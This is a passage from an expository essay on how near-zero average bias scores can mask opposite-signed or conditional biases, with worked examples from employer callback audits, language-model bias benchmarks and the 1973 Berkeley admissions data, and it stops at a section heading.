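# When a Neutral Average Score Hides Biases in Opposite Directions

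## How opposite biases add up to a neutral score

A bias test checks whether a system treats two sides differently. The system may be a company's hiring process, a university's admissions, a school exam or an AI language model, and the sides may be men and women, two political parties, or a stereotype and its opposite. Testers usually take many measurements and report the average. A system that strongly favours one side in some situations and the other side just as strongly in others averages out near zero, as does a system whose bias appears only in situations the testers never tried. Readers tend to take an average near zero as a sign of neutrality, so they can miss both kinds of bias.

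"Bias" here means only a measured difference. International standards for AI use the word similarly. Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, gives their definition as a "systematic difference in treatment" of objects, people or groups, with unwanted bias discussed in the context of fairness. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, call a model biased only in the sense that it performs substantively differently for some groups than for others. A difference can be fair, as when trained welders outscore untrained ones on a welding test. Whether it is unfair depends on what causes it, who bears it and what might justify it.

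### The arithmetic

A signed bias includes direction, so it is +0.30 if the system leans towards one side and −0.30 if it leans equally far towards the other. An unsigned bias is the size alone, such as the absolute value or the square. Only signed biases can cancel when added together.

A stratum is one of the parts over which a tester averages, such as a department, an employer, a political issue or a test question. Write $b_k$ for the signed bias in stratum $k$ and $w_k$ for that stratum's weight, with the weights summing to one. The aggregate score is then

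$$B = \sum_k w_k b_k.$$

Cancellation means that $B$ is about zero although the $b_k$ are not. To find out how much $B$ leaves out, split each stratum's bias into the aggregate and a deviation from it, $b_k = B + (b_k - B)$, and square both sides:

$$b_k^2 = B^2 + 2B(b_k - B) + (b_k - B)^2.$$

Now take the weighted sum over all strata. The middle term drops out, because the deviations from a weighted mean always sum to zero. That leaves

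$$\sum_k w_k b_k^2 = B^2 + \sum_k w_k (b_k - B)^2.$$

The mean squared bias equals the squared mean bias plus the variance of the bias across strata. The aggregate score $B$ determines only the first term. If $B$ is zero, all of the mean squared bias comes from the variance, which could still be large.

JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, an online guide from a meteorologists' working group, gives an example of ten temperature forecasts whose errors run from 4 degrees too cold to 6 degrees too warm. The mean error is only 0.8 degrees, while the mean absolute error is 2.8 and the mean squared error is 10. By the identity, that 10 is the sum of the squared mean error, 0.64, and the variance of the errors, 9.36, so the mean error misses about 94% of the squared error. The guide warns that a bad forecast can get a perfect mean error "if there are compensating errors", and the US National Weather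 Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* gives the same warning. Absolute and squared errors don't show direction, which is a good reason to report them alongside the mean error.

Suppose a test gives equal weight to four items, two of them positive, but people encounter the positive items more often once the system is in use.

| | Bias | Weight in the test | Weight in use |
|---|---|---|---|
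| Item 1 | +0.30 | 25% | 35% |
| Item 2 | +0.20 | 25% | 35% |
| Item 3 | −0.25 | 25% | 15% |
| Item 4 | −0.25 | 25% | 15% |
| Aggregate score | | 0 | +0.10 |
| Root mean square | | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the test, the biases sum to zero. Their root mean square, which is the square root of the mean squared bias and has the same units as the biases, is about 0.25. In use, the two items with positive biases carry 70% of the weight, so the aggregate becomes 0.35 × 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.20 − 0.30 × 0.25 = +0.10, even though the system has not changed. The zero depended on the mix of items in the test, and that mix often depends on which items were easy to collect. JWGFVR notes that pooling tilts a result towards the conditions most common in the sample. A person who only encounters item 1 faces a bias of +0.30 under either set of weights.

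Some testers count bias in only one direction. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measures how much more natural a stereotype about an Indian social group is to a language model than the opposite of that stereotype. It sets every negative score to zero before averaging so that preferences for the anti-stereotype do not offset preferences for the stereotype. This rule would give the four items above a score of 0.125. It would give the same score to a very different system, one with a bias of exactly +0.125 on every item. Using the rule means judging that a preference against a stereotype does not count as bias. That may be right for a given purpose, but it is a judgement about harm that cannot be derived from a formula.

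### What gets averaged

Testers average over items, groups, types of error, causal paths and prompts, and biases can cancel over any of them.

The plainest case is an exam in which some questions favour one group and some favour another, among people of equal ability. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, and its effects can balance out in the total score. Li, Khot and colleagues (2020), in *UnQovering Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions*, encountered a related problem with questions that have no right answer, such as which of two named people was a hunter. Most of their scores were low and a few were high, and they found that an average or a median would "wash away biased predictions". They instead took each group's most extreme score, ignoring sign, and averaged those.

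Averaging across groups may dilute a strong bias in one of them. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) scored language models from −1 (always against the stereotype) to +1 (always with it) on six dimensions: age, gender, region, religion, caste and socioeconomic status. When the text named the groups outright and also contained the correct answer, Llama-3.3-70B averaged −0.05, but it scored −0.50 on region. In an equally weighted average of six dimensions, the region score contributes only −0.08, and mildly stereotypical scores on the other five, about +0.04 on average, offset part of that. Pooling groups of unequal composition can even reverse a relation that holds within each group, which is known as Simpson's paradox.

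Opposite types of error offset each other in any score that only compares totals. In a made-up year of rain forecasts from JWGFVR, the forecaster predicts rain on 120 days and it rains on 105, a modest excess of 14%. But the forecaster makes 38 false alarms and 23 misses, so the forecast is wrong on 61 days. With 38 of each, the totals would match even though the forecast would be wrong on 76 days.

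Opposite effects along different causal paths are harder to detect, because separating them takes an extra experimental condition. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) measured how strongly language models show human-like errors of judgement, such as being swayed by the framing of a choice. They asked for the same decisions with no earlier message from a user, after a neutral message, and after a message containing biased reasoning. For GPT-4o, having any earlier message raised the strength of bias by 0.019, and the biased content lowered it by 0.020. Comparing only the first and last conditions would have shown no effect. (Effects along paths are added, not averaged, so each has a weight of one. The identity above does not apply because it needs weights that sum to one, but the effects cancel in the same way.) Both effects are small, and GPT-4o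 was still biased, with a bias strength of 0.378 both without any message and with the biased one.

Testers sometimes want biases caused by a prompt's wording to cancel out. Li and colleagues told a question-answering model that Gerald lives in the same city as Jennifer and asked who was a hunter. The model gave Gerald 0.26 and Jennifer 0.73. With the names in the other order, it gave Gerald 0.54 and Jennifer 0.45. So Li and colleagues averaged over both orders and subtracted the scores for the opposite question, "Who can never be a hunter?" The result was +0.16 for Gerald and −0.15 for Jennifer, a stereotype that the first order alone would have reversed. This is a sensible way to remove the effect of name order from a measurement, but the model still has the bias, and a user who types the names in one order gets its full effect. *CoEval* (2026) applies the same idea to panels of AI judges,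 some of which score long answers higher and others lower.

Many averages do not hide opposite biases. *BiasLab* (2026) pools bias scores on six workplace topics across twelve languages, then splits them by language again. On every topic, the bias in each language had the same direction as the pooled result, and only its size varied. The pooled scores alone could not have shown this, and splitting them took little effort.

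### Three explanations of a near-zero mean

A mean near zero may indicate that the system has little bias anywhere, that it has strong biases that cancel, or that the measurements are too noisy to tell. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) found that language models' average stereotype scores moved closer to neutral when the test items were translated out of English. The average alone could not establish the obvious reading, that the models were less biased on average, because the other two explanations were also possible.

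Statisticians have long drawn a similar distinction between little bias and cancelling bias in randomized experiments. *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (2014) explains that Jerzy Neyman proposed testing whether a treatment's average effect is zero, while Ronald Fisher proposed testing whether its effect is zero for every individual. Fisher's hypothesis implies Neyman's, but not the reverse, because a drug that helps half the patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect. A neutral aggregate score is evidence for a hypothesis like Neyman's, but people who call a system unbiased because of that score usually mean something closer to Fisher's.

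It would be convenient if an unsigned measure settled the matter, with a large root mean square proving cancellation. Noise spoils this. A random error of +0.2 and one of −0.2 cancel in a signed average but both push an unsigned one up. For the variance across groups, Lum and colleagues derive the exact inflation:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

If the four items from the table had no bias, but the tester measured each with a standard error of 0.25, the expected mean squared bias would be 0.0625 and its square root 0.25, the same figure that real cancellation produced. The signed mean would not help much either. Its standard error would be 0.125, so an observed zero would be compatible with a true aggregate of 0.2 in either direction. On a standard income dataset, Lum and colleagues found that the usual measures showed statistically significant differences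 between groups, but that these differences were no longer significant once they corrected for noise.

Repeated measurement can distinguish real opposite biases from noise. If a tester measures each stratum twice, with independent errors, and multiplies the two readings, the product averages the square of the true bias, because independent errors contribute nothing on average. Four unbiased but noisy items would then give a mean product of about 0, and the four items in the table would give about 0.064. This check matters particularly for language models. Li and colleagues concede that a model answering completely at random would count as fair under their averaged score, because its individual scores would cancel. Testers also need to know the noise floor, which is the size of difference their measurement shows when nothing relevant has changed.

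### Cancellation and conditional bias

When biases cancel, anyone with the scores for each stratum can see them, but conditional bias appears only in some conditions, and the test contains none of them. In the formula, the strata where the bias appears have a weight of zero in the test and a positive weight in use. The root mean square misses them just as the mean does, since a squared bias times zero is still zero. Adding more items of the same sort only makes the tester more confident in the wrong answer.

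Vedula and colleagues described two people to eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and asked questions such as which person had trouble remembering things. Nothing in the text settled the question, so the correct answer was "unknown". When the text called one person old and the other young, the models mostly declined to guess, and their average bias score was 0.05. When the text instead said that Person A had wrinkles and Person B had smooth skin, the average rose to 0.31, and the score rose for all eight models. When the researchers replaced these cues with irrelevant facts, such as the colour of a person's pen, the models again answered correctly at least 93% of the time, so the longer wording did not explain the increase. These models would have passed a test that used only explicit labels, and no reanalysis of its results would have revealed the bias.

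The condition missing from a test can be as ordinary as an earlier message in the conversation. Most tests of judgement errors in language models use a single isolated prompt. When Weerasekara and colleagues put one neutral user message before the question, the bias strength of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, rose from 0.350 to 0.436. Added context can also make a bias disappear. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had models choose "he" or "she" for people in various roles, such as a mechanic. On isolated sentences, the choices followed cultural stereotypes. After one extra sentence containing a pronoun for somebody else, such as the mechanic's customer, the correlation with stereotypes weakened or vanished, and the other person's pronoun became the best predictor of the model's choice.

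No test can include every condition, so testers have to choose, and one model's results are a poor guide to another's. In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept a set of stereotype questions fixed and varied the place, the year, the style of speech and the imagined observer. They ask only "under what conditions does bias appear?" and do not claim to measure true bias or harm. Describing the observer as unlike the person addressed, rather than similar to them, raised DeepSeek v3.2's rate of stereotyped answers by 13 percentage points. The same change in wording changed Claude Haiku 4.5's rate by a tenth of a point.

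## Gender gaps among 108 large American employers

Hiring offers a well-measured case of cancellation because researchers can send the same employer many applications that differ at random. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 fictitious applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. They aimed for 125 vacancies per company, each in a different US county, and eight applications per vacancy. Half of the applicants had distinctively Black names and half had distinctively white names. Within each group, about half of the names were distinctively female and the rest distinctively male. The researchers also randomized each applicant's age, schools and work history.

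The researchers then recorded whether the employer tried to reach the applicant by phone, text or email within 30 days. Employers did so for about 24% of applications. Because the researchers assigned names to applications at random, any difference in contact rates beyond sampling error must come from how employers responded to the names.

### A zero average and a wide spread

Employers contacted women 0.02 percentage points more often than men, with a standard error of 0.3 points. The experiment was large enough to rule out an average gap of about 0.6 points or more in either direction. By the usual standard, these employers as a group were neutral between men and women.

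After removing sampling error, Kline and colleagues estimated that the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies, with gaps spread roughly evenly on both sides of zero. They rejected the hypothesis that no company favoured women (p below 0.01) and, with weaker evidence, the hypothesis that no company favoured men (p = 0.05). Among the 72 companies that stayed in the experiment throughout, the standard deviation was 2.1 points.

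Most companies had gaps close to zero, and a few had large ones. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for 56% of the combined size of all the gaps, regardless of direction. At four apparel retailers, men were at an estimated disadvantage of 6.1 points on average, and at two wholesalers of durable goods, women were at a disadvantage of 3.4 points. Industry explained about half of the variation between companies.

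For race, by contrast, there was no evidence that any company favoured Black names, though companies differed in how far they favoured white names. On average, employers contacted applicants with Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than applicants with white names, with a standard error of only 0.17 points.

| Percentage points | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.02 (favouring women) | 2.1 (favouring white names) |
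| Standard deviation across companies | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Root mean square gap | 2.7 | 2.8 |

The last row combines the first two using the identity from the previous section (mean squared bias equals squared mean plus variance). By that measure, companies' gender gaps were about as large as their racial gaps. An audit that reported only averages would have found a serious racial problem and no gender problem. US law does not let one employer's preference make up for another's, so a company that passes over men because they are men breaks the Civil Rights Act even if other employers favor men.

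The average gender gap of zero also combined opposite effects by race. A female name raised the contact rate by 0.7 percentage points for white applicants and lowered it by the same amount for Black applicants. Each effect was only marginally significant, but the 1.4-point difference between them was significant at the 5% level.

### Separating real variation from sampling error

The estimated gaps would differ even if every company were neutral, because each is based on at most about 1,000 applications and chance can easily move it by a percentage point or two. Kline and colleagues therefore had to show that the gaps varied more than chance would explain. For each company, they divided the deviation from the average gap by the company's standard error and squared the result. They then added up the 108 squares. If all companies had the same true gap, the total would be around 107. It was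 205 for gender and 277 for race.

That test shows that the gaps really do vary across companies, but not by how much. As the previous section showed, sampling error inflates the raw variance, here by the average of $s_f^2$, the squared standard error of company $f$'s gap. Kline and colleagues estimated $s_f^2$ from how much the gaps differed among jobs at the same company, then subtracted its average across companies from the raw variance.

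The other approach, described earlier, multiplies two independent measurements, here one from each half of a company's jobs. Suppose four companies have true gaps of 3 points, two favoring men and two favoring women, and chance moves the estimate from each half up or down by 2 points.

| Company | True gap | First half | Second half | First half squared | Product of halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
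| A | +3 | +5 | +5 | 25 | 25 |
| B | +3 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −3 | −1 | −5 | 1 | 5 |
| D | −3 | −5 | −1 | 25 | 5 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 9 |

The true variance is 9. The first half alone gives 13, which is too large by the error variance of 4. Subtracting 4 gives 9, and so does averaging the products. Now suppose all four companies are neutral and the errors stay the same. The first half reads +2, −2, +2 and −2, and the second reads +2, −2, −2 and +2. The average square is 4, which looks like real variation, but the products are 4, 4, −4 and −4, and they average zero. (The errors in this example balance exactly. Real errors do so only on average, which is why the method needs many companies or many measurements. If the average gap is not zero, as with race, its square must also come off.)

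The two approaches are closely related. With $J$ jobs at company $f$, an estimated gap of $\hat\Delta_{fj}$ at job $j$ and an estimated gap of $\hat\Delta_f$ for the company as a whole, Kline and colleagues show that

$$\hat\Delta_f^2 - s_f^2 = \frac{2}{J(J-1)} \sum_{j<l} \hat\Delta_{fj}\,\hat\Delta_{fl}.$$

The right-hand side is the average product over all pairs of different jobs at the company. Subtracting the noise therefore leaves only what those jobs have in common.

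Comparing gaps across time and place also helps to show where a bias comes from. The researchers sent the applications in five waves, interrupted by the pandemic. The standard deviation for gender was 2.9 points when they multiplied gaps from different waves and 2.7 when they multiplied gaps from different states. Neither figure is below the original 2.7. Both would have been much lower if the preferences had been temporary or limited to managers in one region, so the gaps look like lasting, nationwide features of the companies.

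### What the first contact leaves out

The experiment measured only how often employers phoned applicants. An employer that phones men and women equally often may still favour one group in interviews, job offers or pay. Kline and colleagues warn that an audit of this kind can miss biases at those later stages. It can also miss biases against applicants with other qualifications. The jobs in this experiment required neither a college degree nor much work experience, according to WRAL TechWire's *What Researchers Discovered When They Sent 80,000 Fake Resumes to U.S. Jobs*.

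Callback gaps can be different in jobs for graduates. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements. In management occupations, white women, Black women, Black men and Hispanic men received 18 to 28% fewer callbacks than otherwise identical white men. A neutral average from an experiment on entry-level jobs in shops and warehouses is therefore poor evidence about management jobs, which that experiment did not include.

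Braun and colleagues also point out that comparing companies pools the different jobs each one advertises. A company's gap is an aggregate score, so opposite biases can cancel inside it, and a company with a gap of zero could still treat men and women differently in most of its vacancies. Kline and colleagues found signs of this at a typical large company, which tended to favour women for jobs dealing with customers and men for jobs requiring manual skills. They estimated the standard deviation of racial gaps at about 7 points across individual jobs, compared with 1.9 across companies. For gender gaps across jobs, the figure was about 9.

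The companies that favoured men when contacting applicants tended to be in industries that employ fewer women and have larger unexplained pay gaps between men and women. This correlation across industries does not show that the hiring gaps caused the pay gaps. But if the jobs where employers favour men pay better, women lose more from the overall pattern than men do, even with an average contact gap of zero.

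### Naming single companies

Showing that some companies discriminate by gender is much easier than identifying which ones. If all 108 were neutral, about five would still have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Fourteen did, which is too many for chance alone. But Kline and colleagues could only establish that at least 17% of companies had a gender gap, so as many as 83% might have none. In that case, four or five of the fourteen would be due to chance, and an investigator who accused all fourteen could be wrong about a third of them.

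To keep the expected share of false accusations at 5% or less, the researchers could identify only one company as discriminating by gender, an apparel retailer that favoured women. A different way of computing the p-values raised the total to eight. For race, where many more companies had a real gap, they could identify 23 under the same limit.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, took on the less demanding task of sorting 97 of the companies into grades by racial gap. Their rule ranks one company below another only if the probability that it discriminates more is at least 80%. Using each company's industry as well as its own results, they arrived at four grades, which they expected to put about 5% of pairs in the wrong order and to explain 47% of the variation between companies. Because the rule requires this much confidence, many pairs share a grade, and the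 expected correlation with the true ranking was only 0.32. Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) later graded the gender gaps too and published the companies' names.

So a tester who finds a large corrected variance may be unable to identify the strata responsible for it, even with 1,000 observations in each, but the variance can still be real.

### The same design with language models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, replaced the employers with language models. They took 6,006 real entry-level job postings, matched to the original experiment's mix of companies, and created four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. Fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, each played a hiring manager who considered one candidate at a time and answered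 "yes" or "no" to offering a phone screen.

The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. (Gao and colleagues say this is larger than the gap among human employers, which they put at 1.6 points, but the 2022 paper reports 2.1.) Nine of the thirteen later models significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B, and the other four had no significant gap. The average across all fourteen models is about 0.6 points in favour of Black names, which is far from the result for either GPT-3.5-turbo or Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers tested thirteen of the models for gender gaps and found a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten later models favoured women, and two had gaps near zero.

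Gao and colleagues do not report how the gaps varied by company or occupation. They do report how many pairs received different answers in each direction, which an average gap leaves out. The figures for the four OpenAI models are:

| Model | Average gap (points, + favours white names) | Only the white name got "yes" | Only the Black name got "yes" | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
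| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | 3.8% |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |

Gao and colleagues describe a shift from favouring white names in GPT-3.5-turbo to favouring Black names in GPT-4o-mini and then towards neutrality in GPT-5.4-mini, which is correct for the average gap. But GPT-5.4-mini changed its answer when the name changed about twice as often as GPT-4o-mini did, and its average gap is closer to zero because the changes in the two directions nearly balanced. GPT-oss-120b changed its answer in more than one pair in nine. The audit's significance test compares only the number of changes in each direction, so it cannot distinguish a model whose answers don't depend on names from one whose answers change equally often in both directions.

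These changes are not yet evidence of opposite racial biases. Swapping the names changes the suggested race, but it also changes the wording, and a model that is close to undecided may change its answer after any small edit. Swapping one white name for another would show how often answers change when the suggested race stays the same, but Gao and colleagues report no such comparison. Setting the models to always give their most likely answer does not solve the problem, because the names and work histories still vary at random from pair to pair.

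Their data could largely settle the question. Each posting has a company, a job title and four independently drawn pairs of candidates. For each company or occupation, an analyst could compute the racial gap from two of the pairs and again from the other two, then multiply the results, as Kline and colleagues did with jobs and waves. Once the overall gap is removed, the products should average about zero if a model merely reacts erratically to names, but their average should be positive if it favours white names for some kinds of job and Black names for others.

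## Berkeley admissions in 1973 and Simpson's paradox

In a hiring experiment, researchers can send every company the same mix of men and women, but real applicants choose where to apply. If men and women choose differently, their overall success rates depend on where they applied as well as how institutions treated them. The best-known example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell studied in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975).

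In 1973, Berkeley's 101 departments decided on 12,763 applications. They admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. If men and women had been admitted at the same rate, about 277 more women would have got in, a shortfall far too large to be due to chance.

### The missing culprits

Departments made most of the admissions decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the ones responsible for the campus-wide shortfall of 277 women, but no group of departments could account for it. They set aside 16 departments that had no women applicants or rejected nobody, which left 85. Four of these admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26 women, and six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

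As with the 108 employers, some of these results could be due to chance. In the department with the strongest result against women, chance would produce a gap that extreme only 69 times in 100,000. But the probability that at least one of 85 departments would show such a gap by chance was about 6%. The corresponding probability for the department with the strongest result against men was about 0.2%.

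The explanation is that departments that attracted many women tended to reject most of their applicants, men included. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of those to mechanical engineering. The correlation between the share of men among applicants and the share of applicants admitted was 0.56 across the 85 departments and 0.65 across the 17 largest.

Bickel and colleagues then recalculated how many women Berkeley would have admitted if each department had admitted women at its overall admission rate, and got 1,433. Berkeley had admitted 1,493, or 60 more, a difference that chance would produce about three times in a thousand. In the four previous years, the number of women admitted ranged from 4 fewer than expected to 25 more, differences small enough to be explained by chance.

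### How a pooled gap mixes two things

Write $p_{Wk}$ and $p_{Mk}$ for the shares of women and men that department $k$ admits, and $q_{Wk}$ and $q_{Mk}$ for the shares of all women and all men who apply there. Women's overall admission rate is the sum of $q_{Wk}\,p_{Wk}$ over departments, and men's is the sum of $q_{Mk}\,p_{Mk}$. Subtract one from the other, then add and subtract $q_{Wk}\,p_{Mk}$:

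$$P_W - P_M = \sum_k q_{Wk}\,(p_{Wk} - p_{Mk}) + \sum_k (q_{Wk} - q_{Mk})\,p_{Mk}.$$

The first sum contains the gaps within departments. The second is a composition effect, which depends on who applies where and would remain even if every department treated men and women the same way.

The six largest departments received over a third of all applications. Together, they admitted 44.5% of male applicants and 30.4% of female applicants, according to R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, which describes a copy of their data included with the statistical software R.

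| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted | Gap in points (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | +20 |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | +5 |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | −3 |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | +2 |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | −4 |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | +1 |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% | −14 |

Departments A and B admitted most of their applicants, and just over half of the men applied to one of them, compared with only 7% of the women. In the formula, the composition effect is −14.3 points and the gaps within departments contribute +0.1, for a pooled gap of −14.2.

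That +0.1 does not show that each department was neutral. The formula weights each department by its share of the women, so department A's 20-point gap gets only 6% of the weight. A textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves, excerpted in the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, instead weights departments by their total number of applicants, which gives adjusted admission rates of 43% for women and 39% for men, a gap of 4 points in women's favour. Weighting by men's applications increases the gap to 7 points.

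The Berkeley data are the standard illustration of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation found within every subgroup disappears or reverses in the pooled data. They don't quite fit, since two of the six departments admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Bickel and colleagues invented an example in which the gap comes only from where men and women apply. A department of "machismatics" admits half of its 400 male and 200 female applicants, and a department of "social warfare" admits a third of its 150 men and 450 women. Each department admits men and women at the same rate, yet together they admit 45% of the men and 38% of the women.

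### When pooling hides a bias

At Berkeley, pooling admissions figures across departments produced a gap that the departments' decisions did not explain. Pooling can also hide a real gap. Suppose groups X and Y each send 100 applicants to two departments.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Department A | 32 of 40 admitted (80%) | 42 of 60 admitted (70%) |
| Department B | 18 of 60 admitted (30%) | 8 of 40 admitted (20%) |
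| Both | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Both groups have an overall admission rate of 50%, although Y is 10 points behind in each department. Y's applicants more often chose the easier department, which raised the group's overall rate by 10 points and exactly offset the gap within departments. An auditor who saw only the bottom row would find no difference between the groups.

Both departments here are biased against Y by the same amount, so any weighted average of their two gaps is −10 points. The auditor got zero only by pooling the applicants before computing a gap. Computing the gap in each department first and then averaging would reveal this bias. It would not reveal the biases in the earlier sections, which had opposite signs in different strata and so cancel when the gaps are averaged.

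### A test that corrects for composition

The count of 60 extra women at Berkeley came from what statisticians now call the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, or CMH test. For each department, the test compares the number of women admitted, $O_k$, with the number expected if the department had admitted both sexes at its overall rate, $E_k$. It adds up the differences, squares the total and divides by the variance that chance would produce:

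$$\chi^2_{\text{CMH}} = \frac{\left[\sum_k (O_k - E_k)\right]^2}{\sum_k V_k}.$$

Because the test compares applicants only with others in the same department, a difference in where the groups apply cannot create a gap or hide one. But it adds before it squares. If $m_k$ men and $w_k$ women apply to department $k$, a little algebra gives

$$O_k - E_k = \frac{m_k w_k}{m_k + w_k}\,(p_{Wk} - p_{Mk}),$$

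so the total is a weighted sum of signed gaps, and gaps in opposite directions cancel.

Bickel and colleagues illustrate this with two invented departments. Machismatics admits 250 men and 50 women, which is 50 women too few. Social warfare admits 200 women and no men, which is 50 women too many, so the two gaps add up to zero. The next table compares this case with the other two examples and gives each gap as how far women, or group Y, are ahead or behind.

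| Example | Gaps in the two departments (points) | Pooled gap (points) | Total in the CMH test (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair departments | 0 and 0 | −7 | 0 |
| Opposite biases | −37.5 and +44.4 | −7 | 0 |
| Groups X and Y | −10 and −10 | 0 | −4.8 |

The first two rows have the same pooled gap and the same CMH total, although one describes two fair departments and the other describes two extremely biased ones. Only the separate gaps tell them apart. In the third row, the CMH total does reveal the bias against Y that the pooled gap conceals. (With 200 applicants the result is not significant, at P = 0.12. With 2,000 in the same proportions, it would be overwhelming.)

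SAS's software manual *The FREQ Procedure* warns that Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel (CMH) statistics have low power to detect an association when some strata show the opposite pattern to others. A nonsignificant result may therefore mean either that there is no association or that no pattern is strong or consistent enough to dominate.

One remedy is to square each department's difference before adding, so that direction no longer matters. For the six largest departments at Berkeley, the CMH statistic is about 1.5 (P = 0.22), which suggests no bias in either direction. Adding separate statistics for the six departments gives 19.9, which chance would exceed only about three times in a thousand. Department A, which favoured women, accounts for 17.2 of that total. The gaps in the other five are no larger than chance would produce, so there is little sign of real biases in opposite directions. The CMH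 test missed the one large gap because it combined that gap with the small ones in the other departments.

Bickel and colleagues checked whether opposite biases had cancelled out across the whole campus by combining the departments' results without regard to direction. They found some evidence of bias in 1973 (P = 0.029) but none for 1969 to 1971 (P = 0.99), when the signed totals were close to zero, so large opposite biases are an unlikely explanation for those neutral totals. But they caution that even a large bias in a small department barely affects such measures.

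Another remedy is to test whether the ratio of men's to women's odds of admission differs between departments. R Documentation's *mantelhaen.test* suggests doing so for the Berkeley data, because the ratio appears to vary. Such a test cannot replace the CMH test. Washington University in St. Louis' *Example of Mantel-Haenzel strata test* (2010) notes that a common version of it, the Breslow–Day test, does not check for vulnerability to Simpson's paradox. In the example of groups X and Y, the odds of admission for X are 1.71 times those for Y in both departments, so a test for differences between departments would find nothing, however many people applied. An auditor therefore needs the CMH test for a bias that the departments share and a second test for biases that differ between them.

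### Which table to trust

The data alone don't show that department is the right variable to split by, though the choice seems natural once someone suggests it. An analyst could equally split by age, home state or exam score, and each split might give a different answer. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, describes a hypothetical study in which students who smoke get higher grades overall, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again within every combination of age and parental income. He argues that no statistical criterion can determine which of these comparisons is right, because that depends on what causes what.

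He illustrates the paradox with a drug trial of 80 patients. Half took the drug, and 50% of them recovered, compared with 40% of the others. Among men, however, 60% recovered with the drug and 70% without it. Among women, the figures were 20% and 30%. A drug cannot change a patient's sex, so the right comparison is within each sex, and the drug does harm. It looked beneficial overall because men recovered more often anyway and were more likely to take it.

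The same numbers can be relabeled so that "men" become patients with low blood pressure after treatment and "women" become patients with high blood pressure. Three-quarters of those who took the drug end up with low blood pressure, compared with a quarter of the others. If nothing else influenced who took it, the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would leave out that benefit, so the combined table is now the right one, and it shows that the drug helps.

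Pearl's general rule is the back-door criterion. To estimate the effect of X on Y, an analyst may split the data by a variable Z if X does not influence Z and if splitting by Z blocks every non-causal path between X and Y, such as one through a common cause. At Berkeley, sex influences which department people apply to, so department is more like blood pressure than like the patient's sex. The pooled gap of 9.7 points across the whole campus is the relevant figure for the total effect of being a woman on the chance of admission. An analyst who wants to know whether committees responded to an applicant's sex has to hold the department fixed by using the separate tables.

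Comparing men and women within the same department can also mislead. The statistician William Kruskal objected to the Berkeley analysis because something unrecorded, such as an applicant's home state, might affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Suppose that only women with exceptional mathematical training apply to engineering, while men of all abilities apply. Equal admission rates would then mean that the department holds women to a higher standard. Bickel and colleagues had to assume that men and women applying in the same discipline were equally qualified, and they conceded that this assumption was false in its broadest sense.

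Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, took up Kruskal's objection and asked whether the six-department data could reveal a direct effect of sex on admission if such a hidden factor exists. Under their assumptions, the data would prove a direct effect only if, for some department $d$,

$$\max_s P(d, \text{admitted} \mid s) + \max_s P(d, \text{rejected} \mid s) > 1,$$

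where $s$ is the applicant's sex. They found no violation in a million simulated draws and concluded that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from these data. In fact, no set of admission decisions could have given any other result. Department C received 32% of the women and 12% of the men. Had it admitted every woman and rejected every man, the sum would still have been only 0.44, and for every other department the maximum is lower. When applicants spread themselves over several departments like this, even blatant discrimination can pass the test.

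### Departments as part of the discrimination

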